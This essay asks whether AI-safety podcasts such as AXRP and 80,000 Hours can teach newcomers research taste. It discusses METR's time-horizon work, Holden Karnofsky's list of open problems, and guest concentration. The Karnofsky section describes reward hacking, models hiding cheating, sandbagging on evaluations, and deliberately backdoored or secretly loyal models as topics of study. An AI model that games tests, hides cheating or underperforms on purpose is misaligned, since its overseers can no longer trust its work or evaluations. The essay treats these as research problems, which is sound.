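Listeners can learn from an interview which problems are open and why a researcher chose one of them. It is much less certain that they can pick up research taste, the judgement a researcher uses to choose problems and methods and decide when to stop. Beginners mostly develop it by doing research and seeing whether their choices were good, which they can't do by listening. But a well-prepared host can get a guest to talk about decisions that researchers rarely write down.

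### The parts of research taste

Suppose Ines has three months for her first interpretability project. She has to choose a problem that matters and that she can make progress on in that time, then predict which experiments will teach her something. If a result shows an odd pattern, she has to judge whether it is a discovery, a bug or chance. If five weeks pass without a clear result, she has to decide whether to carry on.

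Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain part of a model makes it refuse dangerous requests, and she can choose between two experiments to test this. The first would give a positive result 90% of the time if the part causes refusals and 80% if it doesn't, so a positive result would raise her confidence only to 53%. The second would give a positive result 80% of the time if the part causes refusals and 20% if it doesn't, so a positive result would raise her confidence to 80%. A beginner may prefer the first experiment because it is more likely to give a positive result. In practice, Ines has to estimate these percentages herself, which takes research taste.

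She will probably get better at designing experiments faster than at choosing projects, because she can often find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but it may take her months to find out whether the whole project was worth doing.

Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully write down. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know more than they can put into words. An experienced researcher may distrust a graph at a glance and need ten minutes to work out why. Other tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because it seems too obvious to mention. In a personal note, David Demitri Africa argues that saying such things takes some humility or courage, and that it helps because the other person may have very different tacit knowledge. A host who asks basic questions gives the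 guest a reason to say what seems obvious.

Papers contain little of this because authors write them to support a claim. A page about abandoned approaches doesn't support the main result, and projects that fail completely often never become papers. Preetum Nakkiran, whose advice appears in *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021), recommends asking everyone about their "big picture" goals, which he says people almost never put in papers.

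Chris Olah, the interpretability researcher who wrote that note, thinks taste is hard to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. His exercises provide faster but less reliable feedback. For example, a student can list research ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. Students can also watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they had.

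Another of Olah's exercises is to interview researchers about how they pick problems, and perhaps write up the best conversations. Filan does something similar on AXRP, but his listeners cannot ask about their own ideas. Olah describes his note as rough and claims only that exercises like these have helped him and the occasional mentee.

### The project behind one AXRP episode

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Filan talks to a METR researcher about a graph of AI progress that is well known in the field. The conversation, recorded in late September 2025, lasts an hour and 46 minutes.

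The graph comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which Rein co-authored. The researchers wanted a single scale for progress over many years. An ordinary benchmark cannot provide one because its test problems are fixed, and models soon go from failing most of them to solving nearly all of them. METR therefore measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

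The team collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people anything from a second or so to many hours. Professionals attempted most of them, and METR took a typical time from the successful attempts. It then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, since the bracket is zero when t equals h. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 (with natural logarithms) would have about a 30% chance of completing a four-hour task.

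GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### What Filan's questions drew out

Kwa and colleagues begin their paper with dangers such as AI systems developing weapons or copying themselves outside human control. When Filan asked why METR measures software skills, Rein gave a more specific motive. METR worries most that AI systems will take over much of AI research and speed it up until people can no longer check whether new systems are safe. Kwa and colleagues also discuss automated research, but mainly as something that could make the trend steeper. Knowing METR's motive could help someone planning a follow-up guess which extensions METR would find useful. For example, a time horizon for writing fiction would be new but would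 reveal little about whether AI can do AI research.

Rein's account of how the graph began differs slightly from the paper's. Rein remembered that Ben West, who co-led the project, made the first version in December 2024 with models from that year. The horizon seemed to double every four months, so the team added older models to see whether the trend extended backwards. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues describe starting with nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months, or about every three months with only the 2024 models. They decided that forecasts from so little data would be unreliable, and wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were too weak for the longer ones.

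The appendix is the better record of what the team did, because Rein was speaking from memory and did not explain why they needed the short tasks. It also offers a good lesson in judging a result, because the team responded to a dramatic finding by collecting data that might have contradicted it.

Rein added that the faster trend had since predicted new models better than the seven-month one, and his low-confidence guess was that progress would stay on it. He also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 data points. A student who hears both remarks learns that a researcher can have a best guess and still think the evidence for it is poor.

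Rein also admitted to a wrong prediction. He had been extremely sceptical of plotting AI progress against time, because he expected progress to depend on chance events such as which company got a good deal on computer chips. The steady trend surprised him and made him more interested in economics. Researchers have little reason to mention such mistakes in a paper, but a beginner who thinks experts can always spot a good idea would benefit from hearing about them.

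As a rough guide, Rein would become much more concerned once AI systems had a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. METR later ran a randomised trial in which software developers who used AI tools took about 20% longer on average, even though they thought the tools had sped them up. Rein said this result made him less confident in the 40-hour threshold, since people might struggle to describe tasks clearly enough to delegate them.

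Rein also describes an attempt that does not appear in the paper. He finds it intuitive that a task's difficulty for an AI system depends on how many actions it requires. METR had done some analysis of this but found actions hard to define and learned little. He had become more pessimistic about the idea but thought there was a decent chance he would try again. This is a realistic example of setting aside an idea that had not been proved wrong because other work seemed more promising. But Rein did not describe the definitions METR had tried, so a listener who took up the idea could easily repeat METR's work.

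Filan suggested another measure of how hard a task is to automate, the market price of getting someone to do it. METR had looked at something similar, but Rein doubted it would work. In the 1940s, paying people to multiply ten-digit numbers was expensive, so the job would have looked very hard to automate by this measure, but machines soon did it easily.

Filan also asked about a finding that he thought people had neglected. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that benchmarks usually lack, such as unclear goals and changing circumstances. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length.

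Rein said the main problem with such scores was that people disagree about what counts as messy. One of his colleagues would not call any of the tasks messy, because a program marks the answers and the instructions make clear what to do. In real work, deciding what to do is often the hard part. The paper lists automatic marking as a limitation but does not mention that someone at METR took such a strict view.

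Later, Filan and Rein discussed how to choose between two explanations of the same data. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a person. The chance of success on a task of t minutes would then be 2^(−t/h), which halves with every h minutes added, so h is the system's 50% horizon. The longest task it can do 80% of the time would be about a third as long as h, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. Kwa and colleagues had found it to be between a quarter and a sixth as long.

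Rein agreed that METR's own curve fitted the data better. But the data combined different kinds of task, and he did not think it was obvious how to weigh a closer fit against a simpler explanation. There is no formula for this, and students do not often hear an expert reason through it.

### What readers could have learned without the podcast

The paper is more informative than the interview on some points. Rein explained that METR ignored people's failed attempts partly because people fail for many reasons that reveal little about a task's difficulty, such as boredom or unfamiliarity with a tool. An appendix to the paper gives similar reasons but adds that leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. The paper also reports that if METR had measured its human professionals the way it measured AI models, their time horizon would have been only about an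 hour and a half.

Researchers can also publish their doubts in writing. Less than three weeks after the episode, METR (2026) released a note in which one of the paper's main authors corrected several misreadings, including the belief that a time horizon is how long an AI system can work by itself. The author also thought that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

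The appendices and the note contain many of the cautions in the interview. A listener who reads papers closely would mainly learn about the abandoned ideas, the disagreement about messiness, and how Rein changed his mind. Someone who would not otherwise open a 40-page paper would learn much more, and might then know which appendix to read.

### Could a listener start work from Rein's suggestions?

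Near the end, Filan asked what people outside METR could do. Rein's first suggestion was to add more benchmarks to Inspect, an open-source program for running AI evaluations developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute. A competent Python programmer could start on this within days, because the code is public and existing benchmarks can serve as examples.

Rein also wanted people to measure time horizons on other benchmarks. Finding out how long the tasks take people is the expensive part. METR's human attempts added up to 2,529 hours, and Rein guessed that those for the main set of tasks had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He mentioned a cheaper approach by Sean Peters, who had used time estimates from existing cybersecurity benchmarks and added some estimates of his own. A student could copy this approach in another subject, though the times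 would be less accurate.

A third possible project was to count how many times a model can repeat a basic action, such as a step in a long sum, before it makes a mistake. This would need the fewest resources, though Rein thought it would mostly give a rough limit on what models can do.

A listener with programming experience could therefore choose a first project from this answer. Someone without it would have to spend months learning to program, and by then others might have done the work.

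The paper's own list of future work is longer and more technical, and includes better statistical methods and a test of whether the trend really changed in 2024. Outside experts can take on problems like these. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

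They found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A statistician could have found this project by reading the paper. Rein's answer is more useful to a programmer who can't tell which of many projects METR would welcome.

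### Holden Karnofsky's list of open problems

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic earlier in 2025, covered far more projects in less depth. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours episode released that October, he listed 39 he wanted to see, some technical and others on subjects such as biosecurity and how people should treat AI systems.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had found AI safety frustrating for a long time. Around 2016, people who wanted to help could mostly either develop theories or try to persuade others that the problem mattered. AI systems were too weak for interesting experiments, and it was hard to know whether any of the work was useful. By 2025, he thought, there were many projects with clear goals and measurable results.

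He spent less than eight minutes on technical safety and mentioned more than a dozen kinds of work. Several involve training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study it, for example by hiding a security flaw in the code it writes or being secretly loyal to someone. Other researchers could test whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is, which would make safety evaluations unreliable.

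Karnofsky gave the most detail on reward hacking. A model asked to write an app might hard-code the answers the tests expect instead of making the app work. One remedy, which he said seemed to work somewhat, is to tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, and to tell it the opposite in real use. A model that cheats in training is then doing what its trainers allowed, so the training does not reward it for ignoring their wishes.

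Someone who already knows how to train models could turn this into a small experiment. They could train two copies of an open model on programming tasks where cheating is possible, giving only one copy permission to cheat. They would then tell both copies not to cheat on new tasks and count how often each one cheated.

Karnofsky did not describe a set-up like this, so the listener would have to work out the tasks, the training method and the number of runs. He did point out that a model may seem to cheat less because it has become better at hiding it, so the listener would need to read some of the programs as well as run automatic tests. They would also need to look for newer work, because Karnofsky recorded the interview in July 2025 and other researchers may have answered the question since.

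Karnofsky said his list was incomplete, might not contain the best projects, and reflected what he happened to see while working at an AI company. According to the episode notes, his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. His list may therefore include too much work suited to large AI companies and too little suited to universities or small nonprofits.

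He did not expect most listeners to begin alone, and advised them to look for an organisation they liked, get a job there and work on what their manager asked them to try. If several options seemed about equally valuable, he would choose by personal fit. For most people, the list is therefore more useful for deciding where to apply than for starting a project at home.

### Taste needs practice

People who doubt that anyone can learn research taste from a podcast argue that researchers develop judgement by making choices and seeing how they turn out. Someone could listen to every episode of AXRP without finding out whether any of their own ideas were good. They might even become overconfident, because following an expert's reasoning feels much like being able to produce it.

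Guests also describe their decisions in hindsight, so they may forget dead ends or remember a lucky guess as a plan. Rein's account of how the graph began was honest and mostly accurate, but it left out the warning and the repair work in the appendix, which are what a student most needs to see.

Olah makes a related point about people who try to pick the perfect problem or have a brilliant insight before doing any research. He recommends that they help with someone else's project or do short projects of their own. Listening to more interviews would only delay that work.

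A listener can get a little practice by pausing the episode before the guest answers. For example, Filan mentioned a diagram in the paper's appendices that compares which tasks different models succeed at, and asked why models from GPT-4 onwards resembled each other much more than earlier models did. A listener could pause there and write down some explanations, such as similar training data or a shared focus on programming.

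Rein did not know, but he said it might be an artefact of how METR ran the tests, since the oldest models could not use the same set-up as the newer ones. A listener who had not thought of this would learn to check the measurement before explaining the result. The exercise takes a couple of minutes. Its weakness is that the listener compares their guess with Rein's, while a researcher could rerun the models and find out.

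Interviews may help more with finding people who can give proper feedback. A good mentor can tell a student within minutes that an experiment will not work, which the student might have needed weeks to discover. A fellowship applicant who listens to a possible mentor on AXRP can hear which results that person finds convincing and how they respond when someone questions their method. Applicants can learn much less from interviews about the time a mentor spends with students, so they should also ask the mentor's former students.

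Listeners can also prepare better questions. Someone who has heard Rein could ask him which definitions of an action METR tried and why each one failed. He could answer that in five minutes and save them weeks, whereas "What are you working on?" would mostly get a summary of the paper. Listeners still need a chance to ask, and a student with no contacts in the field would have to rely on email, conferences or an online forum.

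Mentors can also be wrong. Christian Szegedy, whose advice also appears in Olah's note, thought most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

### Trials of medical podcasts

Medical educators have tested how much people remember from podcasts. *The impact of driving versus undistracted listening on podcast knowledge acquisition* (Jabbari, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 22 undergraduates with no medical training. Each person listened to one half-hour podcast about medical research at a desk and another in a driving simulator, with the order varied between people. The simulator showed either quiet country roads or a busy city. Participants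 took multiple-choice tests straight afterwards and again a month later.

| Group and time of test | At a desk | Country driving | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, immediately | 70.9% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Residents, one month later | 58.1% | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Undergraduates, immediately | 55.1% | 49.5% | 38.2% |
| Undergraduates, one month later | 36.2% | 35.9% | 34.9% |

Jabbari and colleagues conclude that driving does not harm learning from a podcast, because they found no statistically significant overall difference between listening at a desk, while driving in the country and while driving in the city. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which residents listened on their real commutes, also found no significant difference.

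That conclusion is stronger than the scores justify. Straight after listening, undergraduates scored 17 percentage points lower if they had listened while driving in the city than if they had listened at a desk. With only 41 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, especially among beginners. The difference had almost disappeared a month later, but by then the undergraduates had forgotten most of the material wherever they had listened. The trial also tested only driving, so it gives no direct evidence about listening while running or doing housework.

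The gap between the two groups is much larger than any effect of driving. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing every time would score about 25%. After a month, the undergraduates who listened at a desk scored 36%. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 15% of the answers, compared with about 44% for the residents. The residents may have worked out some answers from their training, and they all listened to podcasts at least daily. Still, the result suggests a machine learning engineer would remember far more of an AXRP episode than someone new to the subject.

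In *Live lecture versus video podcast in undergraduate medical education*, Schreiber, Fukuta and Gordon (2010) randomly assigned 100 medical students to a live lecture or a video with the same slides, script and speaker, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Scores immediately afterwards did not differ significantly between the two formats. Students liked being able to stop and repeat the video but found it less engaging than the lecture. A scripted lecture is quite different from a two-hour conversation, so the trial is only weak evidence on whether people learn well from interviews.

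Lien, Chin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Randomized Comparative Trial of the Knowledge Retention and Usage Conditions* that comparisons with text are scarcer. They randomly assigned medical students to podcasts or blog posts, tested them beforehand, and gave them four weeks to study in their own time and take a second test. This is closer to how people use podcasts than a laboratory session is. For AXRP, the choice between audio and text matters less because Filan publishes transcripts, so someone can listen on the way to work and later reread the parts they found difficult.

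Medical researchers also know more about what listeners recall than about what they do with it. *Exploring the impact, challenges, and integration of podcasts in patient education* summarises a 2022 review which found that podcasts improved doctors' and students' knowledge and behaviour, but no study had data on whether patients did better. Research on AI safety podcasts similarly lacks data on the outcome that matters, which is whether listeners do better research.

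Recall has only a limited bearing on research judgement. A listener who has forgotten Rein's trouble with counting actions cannot use it to avoid the same trouble, but someone who remembers every number in the episode could still choose an uninformative experiment. Some habits, such as checking whether a surprising pattern comes from the way someone ran the test, may last after a listener forgets the facts. The medical trials did not measure these habits.

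Researchers could test judgement more directly by adapting Lien and colleagues' design. They could randomly assign fellowship applicants to an AXRP interview or the matching paper, and give both groups the same amount of time. A few weeks later, the applicants would read plans for several experiments whose results were not yet public, predict the results, and rank the experiments by how informative each would be. The researchers could then compare the predictions with the actual results, and have experts mark the rankings without knowing which group each applicant was in. A fellowship as popular as MATS should have enough applicants for this trial.

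## Do podcasts give a few people too much influence over newcomers?

Podcast hosts have a lot of influence over newcomers because a handful of people decide which AI safety researchers get two hours to explain their views. Most guests appear only once or twice, so individual guests get less airtime than critics might expect. Whether listeners adopt the views they hear is least certain, because surveys measure whom people in the field trust but not whether a podcast led to that trust.

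### How hosts choose guests

In the 2022 interview about how the 80,000 Hours Podcast works, Wiblin said that 80,000 Hours had chosen five or ten problems it considered especially serious, then looked for people at the cutting edge of each one. This is a sensible way to find experts, but people who work on a problem usually believe it is important. The search would be unlikely to find someone who studied AI risk for a year and decided it was not worth their time.

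Wiblin wanted guests with an unusual and instructive view of the world, and tried to get them to explain it fully. Aaron Bergman, one of the students interviewing him, contrasted this with ordinary journalism, where a reporter asks hard questions of someone who is already famous. Wiblin agreed that his gentler method works better when the team has screened the guests. Much of the scrutiny therefore happens before the recording, so listeners do not hear it or know whom the team rejected or why.

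More people now share these decisions. Hutchinson wrote in November 2025 that the hosts had done most of the research and planning themselves, and that 80,000 Hours was hiring staff to suggest topics and find guests. A larger team may know a wider range of people, though everyone on it works for an organisation with the same priorities.

Guests on Filan's show, AXRP, usually need a piece of research to discuss, which keeps the conversation specific but tends to exclude critics who doubt the whole field and have no paper of their own. Because Filan is the only host, the show also reflects his interests, including subjects that few employers hire for. Two episodes cover infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Another is a two-and-a-half-hour discussion of games between computer programs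 that can read each other's source code. Newcomers who judged the job market by AXRP would overestimate the demand for theory, though they might never hear of these ideas if they learned about the field only from job vacancies.

Hosts have also started to argue for their own views. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) heads a list of autumn releases that includes six solo pieces by Wiblin or Luisa Rodriguez and only three new numbered interviews. In one piece, Wiblin proposes barring AI companies from using a model internally until at least six months after its training ends. In another, Rodriguez compares four ways of slowing AI development. Interviewers can influence listeners through their choice of guests and questions, but in these solo pieces hosts present their own conclusions directly to people who may have trusted them for years.

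One show can also influence another. 80,000 Hours quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that he has listened to its podcast since college and that it introduced him to many of the topics he discusses on his own show. A newcomer who follows both may therefore hear less variety than they would expect from two separate shows. Patel's audience also includes people who have never heard of 80,000 Hours, so its podcast may influence them indirectly.

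### How often the same guests return

80,000 Hours listed 277 episodes in its July 2026 index. Will MacAskill had appeared in six, and Holden Karnofsky and Benjamin Todd in five each. All three have close ties to the organisation, since MacAskill and Todd founded it and Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder.

These are extreme cases. The 80,000 Hours archive lists the titles of all 195 numbered episodes from December 2017 to November 2024, which allows a fuller count. The table counts an episode as an AI episode if its title mentions AI, AGI, machine learning, neural networks, language models or a leading AI company. A guest counts as returning if they were on at least two numbered episodes in that period, whatever the subject. The AXRP row covers every interview from the show's launch to August 2026, using the lists on Filan's website and in the show's feed.

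| Podcast | Interviews counted | Returning guests | Interviews with a returning guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast, AI episodes | 38 | 11 | 14 (37%) |
| AXRP | 59 | 4 | 8 (14%) |

The 37% figure depends slightly on the rule used to choose episodes. One of the 38 episodes is mainly about farm animals, and excluding it lowers the share to 35%. Adding five episodes about AI whose titles contain none of the chosen words raises it to 40%. The rule also misses episodes that covered AI among several subjects. By May 2024, 80,000 Hours had labelled 49 episodes as being about AI.

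Most of the difference between the two shows comes from guests who were also on 80,000 Hours to discuss something other than AI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, was on once to discuss how to divide money between causes and once to discuss AI deception. Only three people were on more than one of the 38 AI episodes: the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Nathan Labenz. Together they account for six of those episodes (16%), about the same share as returning guests on AXRP. By this measure, neither show spends most of its time on a small group of guests.

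Inviting a guest back can also be useful. Beth Barnes first went on AXRP to discuss debate between AI systems, then returned to discuss evaluations. Evan Hubinger's first episode was about the theory that training might produce a system with goals of its own, and his later one was about deliberately building small examples of such systems to study. A listener who hears both can see how a theoretical worry led to an experiment. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, returned repeatedly to 80,000 Hours because OpenAI kept changing its plans for its nonprofit.

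Since 2024, however, 80,000 Hours has invited some long-standing guests back to talk about AI. MacAskill's first four episodes were mainly about ethics and effective altruism, while his two most recent ones in the index are about AI. Toby Ord, whose early interviews were about the long-run future and the ethics of doing good, came back to discuss what graphs of AI progress really show. Both may have useful things to say, but a listener who came to trust MacAskill on moral philosophy could also trust his views on how fast AI will develop, where he has much less of an advantage over other guests.

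Some AI shows rely far more on one guest. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has been on The Cognitive Revolution 12 times, more than any other guest, often to go through recent AI news. He and the show's host, Labenz, have also both been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast.

Of AXRP's 57 guests, 13 are also in the 80,000 Hours index, including Christiano, Leike, Cotra and Neel Nanda, so someone who moves from 80,000 Hours to AXRP will mostly hear new people.

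### What newcomers hear first

Counting every episode equally understates the influence of a few guests, because newcomers don't choose at random from the 277 episodes. Many probably start with one that a friend or the show itself recommends. The ten-interview AI crash course from 80,000 Hours opens with MacAskill on how AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. Todd closes it with an interview on changing careers, and the list of projects near the end is probably Karnofsky's from October 2025. So the three guests with especially many appearances also seem to appear at the beginning and end of the course, where newcomers first hear why AI matters and then what to do about it.

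An April 2025 collection of career advice from 80,000 Hours also relies heavily on a few people. It has 22 clips from interviews with 16 past guests, including three each from Karnofsky, Todd and Olah. These nine clips last about 53 minutes, or 40% of the roughly 135 minutes of advice. Olah's advice on research taste and on emailing strangers would help someone entering technical work. But he got into leading AI companies without a degree, and the collection includes no one who tried the same thing and failed.

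Many subscribers probably hear only an episode or two a year, so the choice of starting point matters more than it would if everyone kept listening. Whoever made the playlist has more influence on these subscribers than the people who chose the guests for the other 267 episodes.

### Research approaches and sceptics that newcomers rarely hear

Podcast guest lists show some gaps, though the section headings and titles on a podcast page reveal only part of what guests said. Many of the guests who discuss AI risk on The 80,000 Hours Podcast are members of the effective altruism community or close to it. The EA Forum wiki describes the show's notable past guests in general this way, which is too narrow, since the show has also interviewed Ezra Klein and a former US ambassador.

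Some of the listeners who complained in November 2025 that the show had become repetitive also suggested how to fix this. One asked for guests with a different view of how AI will develop, and named François Chollet, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins and Edan Meyer. All five work on AI and doubt that making today's language models larger will be enough to reach AGI. The commenter admitted that the first three might be hard to book, and asked for more interviews like the one in which Ord questioned trends that many effective altruists took for granted, which they had praised.

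The same commenter argued that such interviews would be worthwhile even if the team were 95% sure the sceptics were wrong. A host who talks mostly to people who agree with him stops noticing what other people find unconvincing. Listeners with doubts are also more likely to change their minds if they hear those doubts stated well and then answered.

One team member agreed that it was crucial to find actually different things to cover, and asked for suggestions. Wiblin shared the worry about narrowness. Eight months later, none of the five people the commenter had named was in the 80,000 Hours guest index. Ord did return in August 2026, for an episode titled "Where AGI timelines go wrong".

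AI has improved quickly since those comments, which makes some of this scepticism harder to defend. When METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, it found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as in the year before. But newcomers still have a reason to hear from the sceptics. If future systems work very differently from language models, some methods for understanding or monitoring language models will be useless on them. Ines, who is thinking of spending five years on interpretability, should know which of her methods would still work on such systems, and a guest who expects them to be built has more reason to have thought about that.

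Critics who object to the whole idea of AI safety are rarer still. Neither Timnit Gebru nor Emily Bender, who argue that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, is on either show's guest list. Also missing is Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the opposite extreme, who thinks building superhuman AI with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The two shows therefore mostly present views between these positions. Most employers in the field hold such views too, so the interviews prepare listeners fairly well for a job, but less well for deciding whether the job is worth doing.

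That range includes real disagreement. In 2020, 80,000 Hours released an interview in which Ben Garfinkel examined the classic arguments for AI risk and looked for weaknesses. Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety work at Google DeepMind, came on the podcast in 2023 to discuss how to give both "doomers" and doubters a fair hearing. He returned in June 2026 for an episode billed as explaining where he disagrees with the doomers. 80,000 Hours opens its description of that episode with the view, held by most people in AI safety, that AI systems will probably end up with disastrous goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. Shah is a particularly useful critic for newcomers because he leads a large safety team. They can learn from him that someone may reject the most pessimistic arguments and still think the work is worth a career.

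AXRP has also interviewed a guest from outside the usual circle. Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) features the chief of staff of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers. This work helps make AI more capable, and many safety researchers would rather slow that progress down. Assadi argues that people should let AI systems own property, because AIs that came to depend on property rights would have a reason not to kill or rob humans, since doing so would damage a property system they valued.

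More than an hour of the episode covers possible problems with this argument, such as how humans treat other animals and what happens when AI systems become much better at cooperating with each other. One chapter is about British settlers in Tasmania, who protected property among themselves while taking the land of the people already living there. A listener does not need to know any machine learning to ask whether AI systems could do the same to humans.

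Both shows find it harder to cover failed work, which seldom leads to a paper. A short series of interviews with people who left a research programme after a year or two would give newcomers a perspective that neither show's guests currently offer.

### Who is listening

In the EA Survey, 8.3% of men and 4.4% of women said they had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast. At those rates, in a group of 700 men and 300 women, about 58 men and 13 women would have first heard of it that way. Men would make up 82% of those people, compared with 70% of the whole group.

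The survey reaches only people who joined the movement, so this does not show that 82% of podcast listeners are men. The gap could arise because fewer women listened, or because women who listened were less likely to join. If few women hear the shows, a host could appear on other podcasts or advertise elsewhere to reach more of them. If many women listen but do not join, the problem may lie in the episodes or in what listeners find at events.

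The figures also describe effective altruism, not technical AI safety, and Sam Harris's audience could account for much of the gap. AXRP's listeners might be more or less balanced than his.

Still, a field that relied more on podcasts of this kind would probably recruit a larger share of men than it does now. Newcomers who came through the same few shows would also tend to speak good English, have several spare hours a week, and enjoy long abstract conversations. Some of these traits are useful in a researcher, but people who enjoy a three-hour discussion aren't necessarily good at experiments, and an excellent engineer may stop listening after ten minutes.

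### Attachment to hosts

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial relationship" to describe how television and radio audiences come to feel that they know a performer who has never met them. The performer talks in a relaxed way, seems to address each person directly, and returns week after week, so the audience builds a shared history with the performer.

Podcasts have all of these features, and some of the advice Keiran Harris gave as producer of The 80,000 Hours Podcast would strengthen them. In the early episodes, Wiblin sounded anxious and tried to speak like a radio presenter. Harris thought the show improved as Wiblin relaxed, made more jokes and let his personality come through. Harris also asked guests to pause every couple of minutes so that Wiblin could react, because listeners find a conversation more engaging than a lecture. These techniques aren't manipulative,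 and they make a long technical discussion easier to follow, but after 50 hours of listening, someone may feel that Wiblin is a friend, and people give a friend's opinion more weight than a stranger's.

Podcast listeners generally trust what they hear. In a late 2022 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 87% of those who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. About 31% trusted it more than news from other sources, and 15% trusted it less. The survey covered news on all kinds of podcasts, so it is only indirect evidence of how much listeners trust Filan's discussion of a paper. Trust can also be justified, for example when a listener has checked several of Filan's summaries against the papers and found them accurate.

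The strongest evidence that a host's personal endorsement can move people is the surge in giving pledges after Sam Harris's interviews with MacAskill, but a pledge takes much less effort than a career change. On a career advice podcast, listeners' attachment to the host might most affect smaller decisions, such as which guest's papers to read or which fellowship to try for. These decisions are easy to reverse individually, but together they can take a newcomer a long way in a direction the host chose.

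### Whom people in the field defer to

Deferring means adopting a view because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most on how soon advanced AI would arrive. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own judgement, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next.

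A few people had a great deal of influence on this question. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky had all been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast by then, and two of them had also been on AXRP. But Kokotajlo had been on neither show, and Yudkowsky still has not been on either. Cotra's AXRP interview was about her very long report, which estimated when AI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with that of the human brain. Respondents may have trusted her because they had read the report, heard her explain it, or seen everyone around them cite it. The survey did not cover their reasons, so it shows that people defer to a few forecasters but not that podcasts are responsible.

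Deferring is often sensible for one person. Ines cannot rebuild every forecast herself before she applies for a fellowship, and Cotra spent far longer on hers than Ines could. The risk is mainly to the field. Suppose 100 newcomers have to choose between two research approaches, only one of which will work. If each thinks independently and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, about 60 will work on the right approach. If they all follow a podcast guest who has a 70% chance of being right, the average rises to 70, but there is a 30% chance that nobody works on the right approach.

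In practice, newcomers do not all follow the same guest, and mentors, funders and employers also affect what they work on. The example still shows why, in a field with a few hundred technical researchers, it is risky for many of them to get their ideas from the same source, even a good one.

Recent episode titles from 80,000 Hours describe Bengio as "the most-cited AI researcher" and Christiano as "one of AI's most careful thinkers". Both descriptions are defensible, and busy people need some reason to choose one three-hour recording over another. But presenting guests this way can encourage newcomers to defer to them before hearing their arguments.

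80,000 Hours has warned its readers not to take its rankings of problems and careers too seriously. A ranking describes what might be best for a large group, and one person's skills can easily matter more than the difference between two positions on the list. Rankings also change. The older ten-episode introduction had a single episode on AI, and a listener who had built a career around its balance of causes would now find the organisation recommending something very different. The warning is good advice, but a written caution on a website may not reach someone who only listens, and it competes with many hours of hosts and guests explaining why AI is the most important problem.

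### Do books and essays do the same thing?

One argument against this worry is that writing concentrates influence at least as much. Yudkowsky's writing was among the most common answers in the 2023 survey of people working on global catastrophic risk, and no podcast was. He had this influence without appearing on either show in the table above. A newcomer who spends 100 hours on one writer's essays hears from only one person, whereas 100 hours of AXRP would include more than 40 guests who disagree about many things.

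This is a good reply to the claim that podcasts make a few guests too powerful, but a weaker defence of hosts. A reader can easily switch from Yudkowsky to one of his critics, whereas someone who listens to all 40 of those guests has heard only people Filan invited, answering only his questions.

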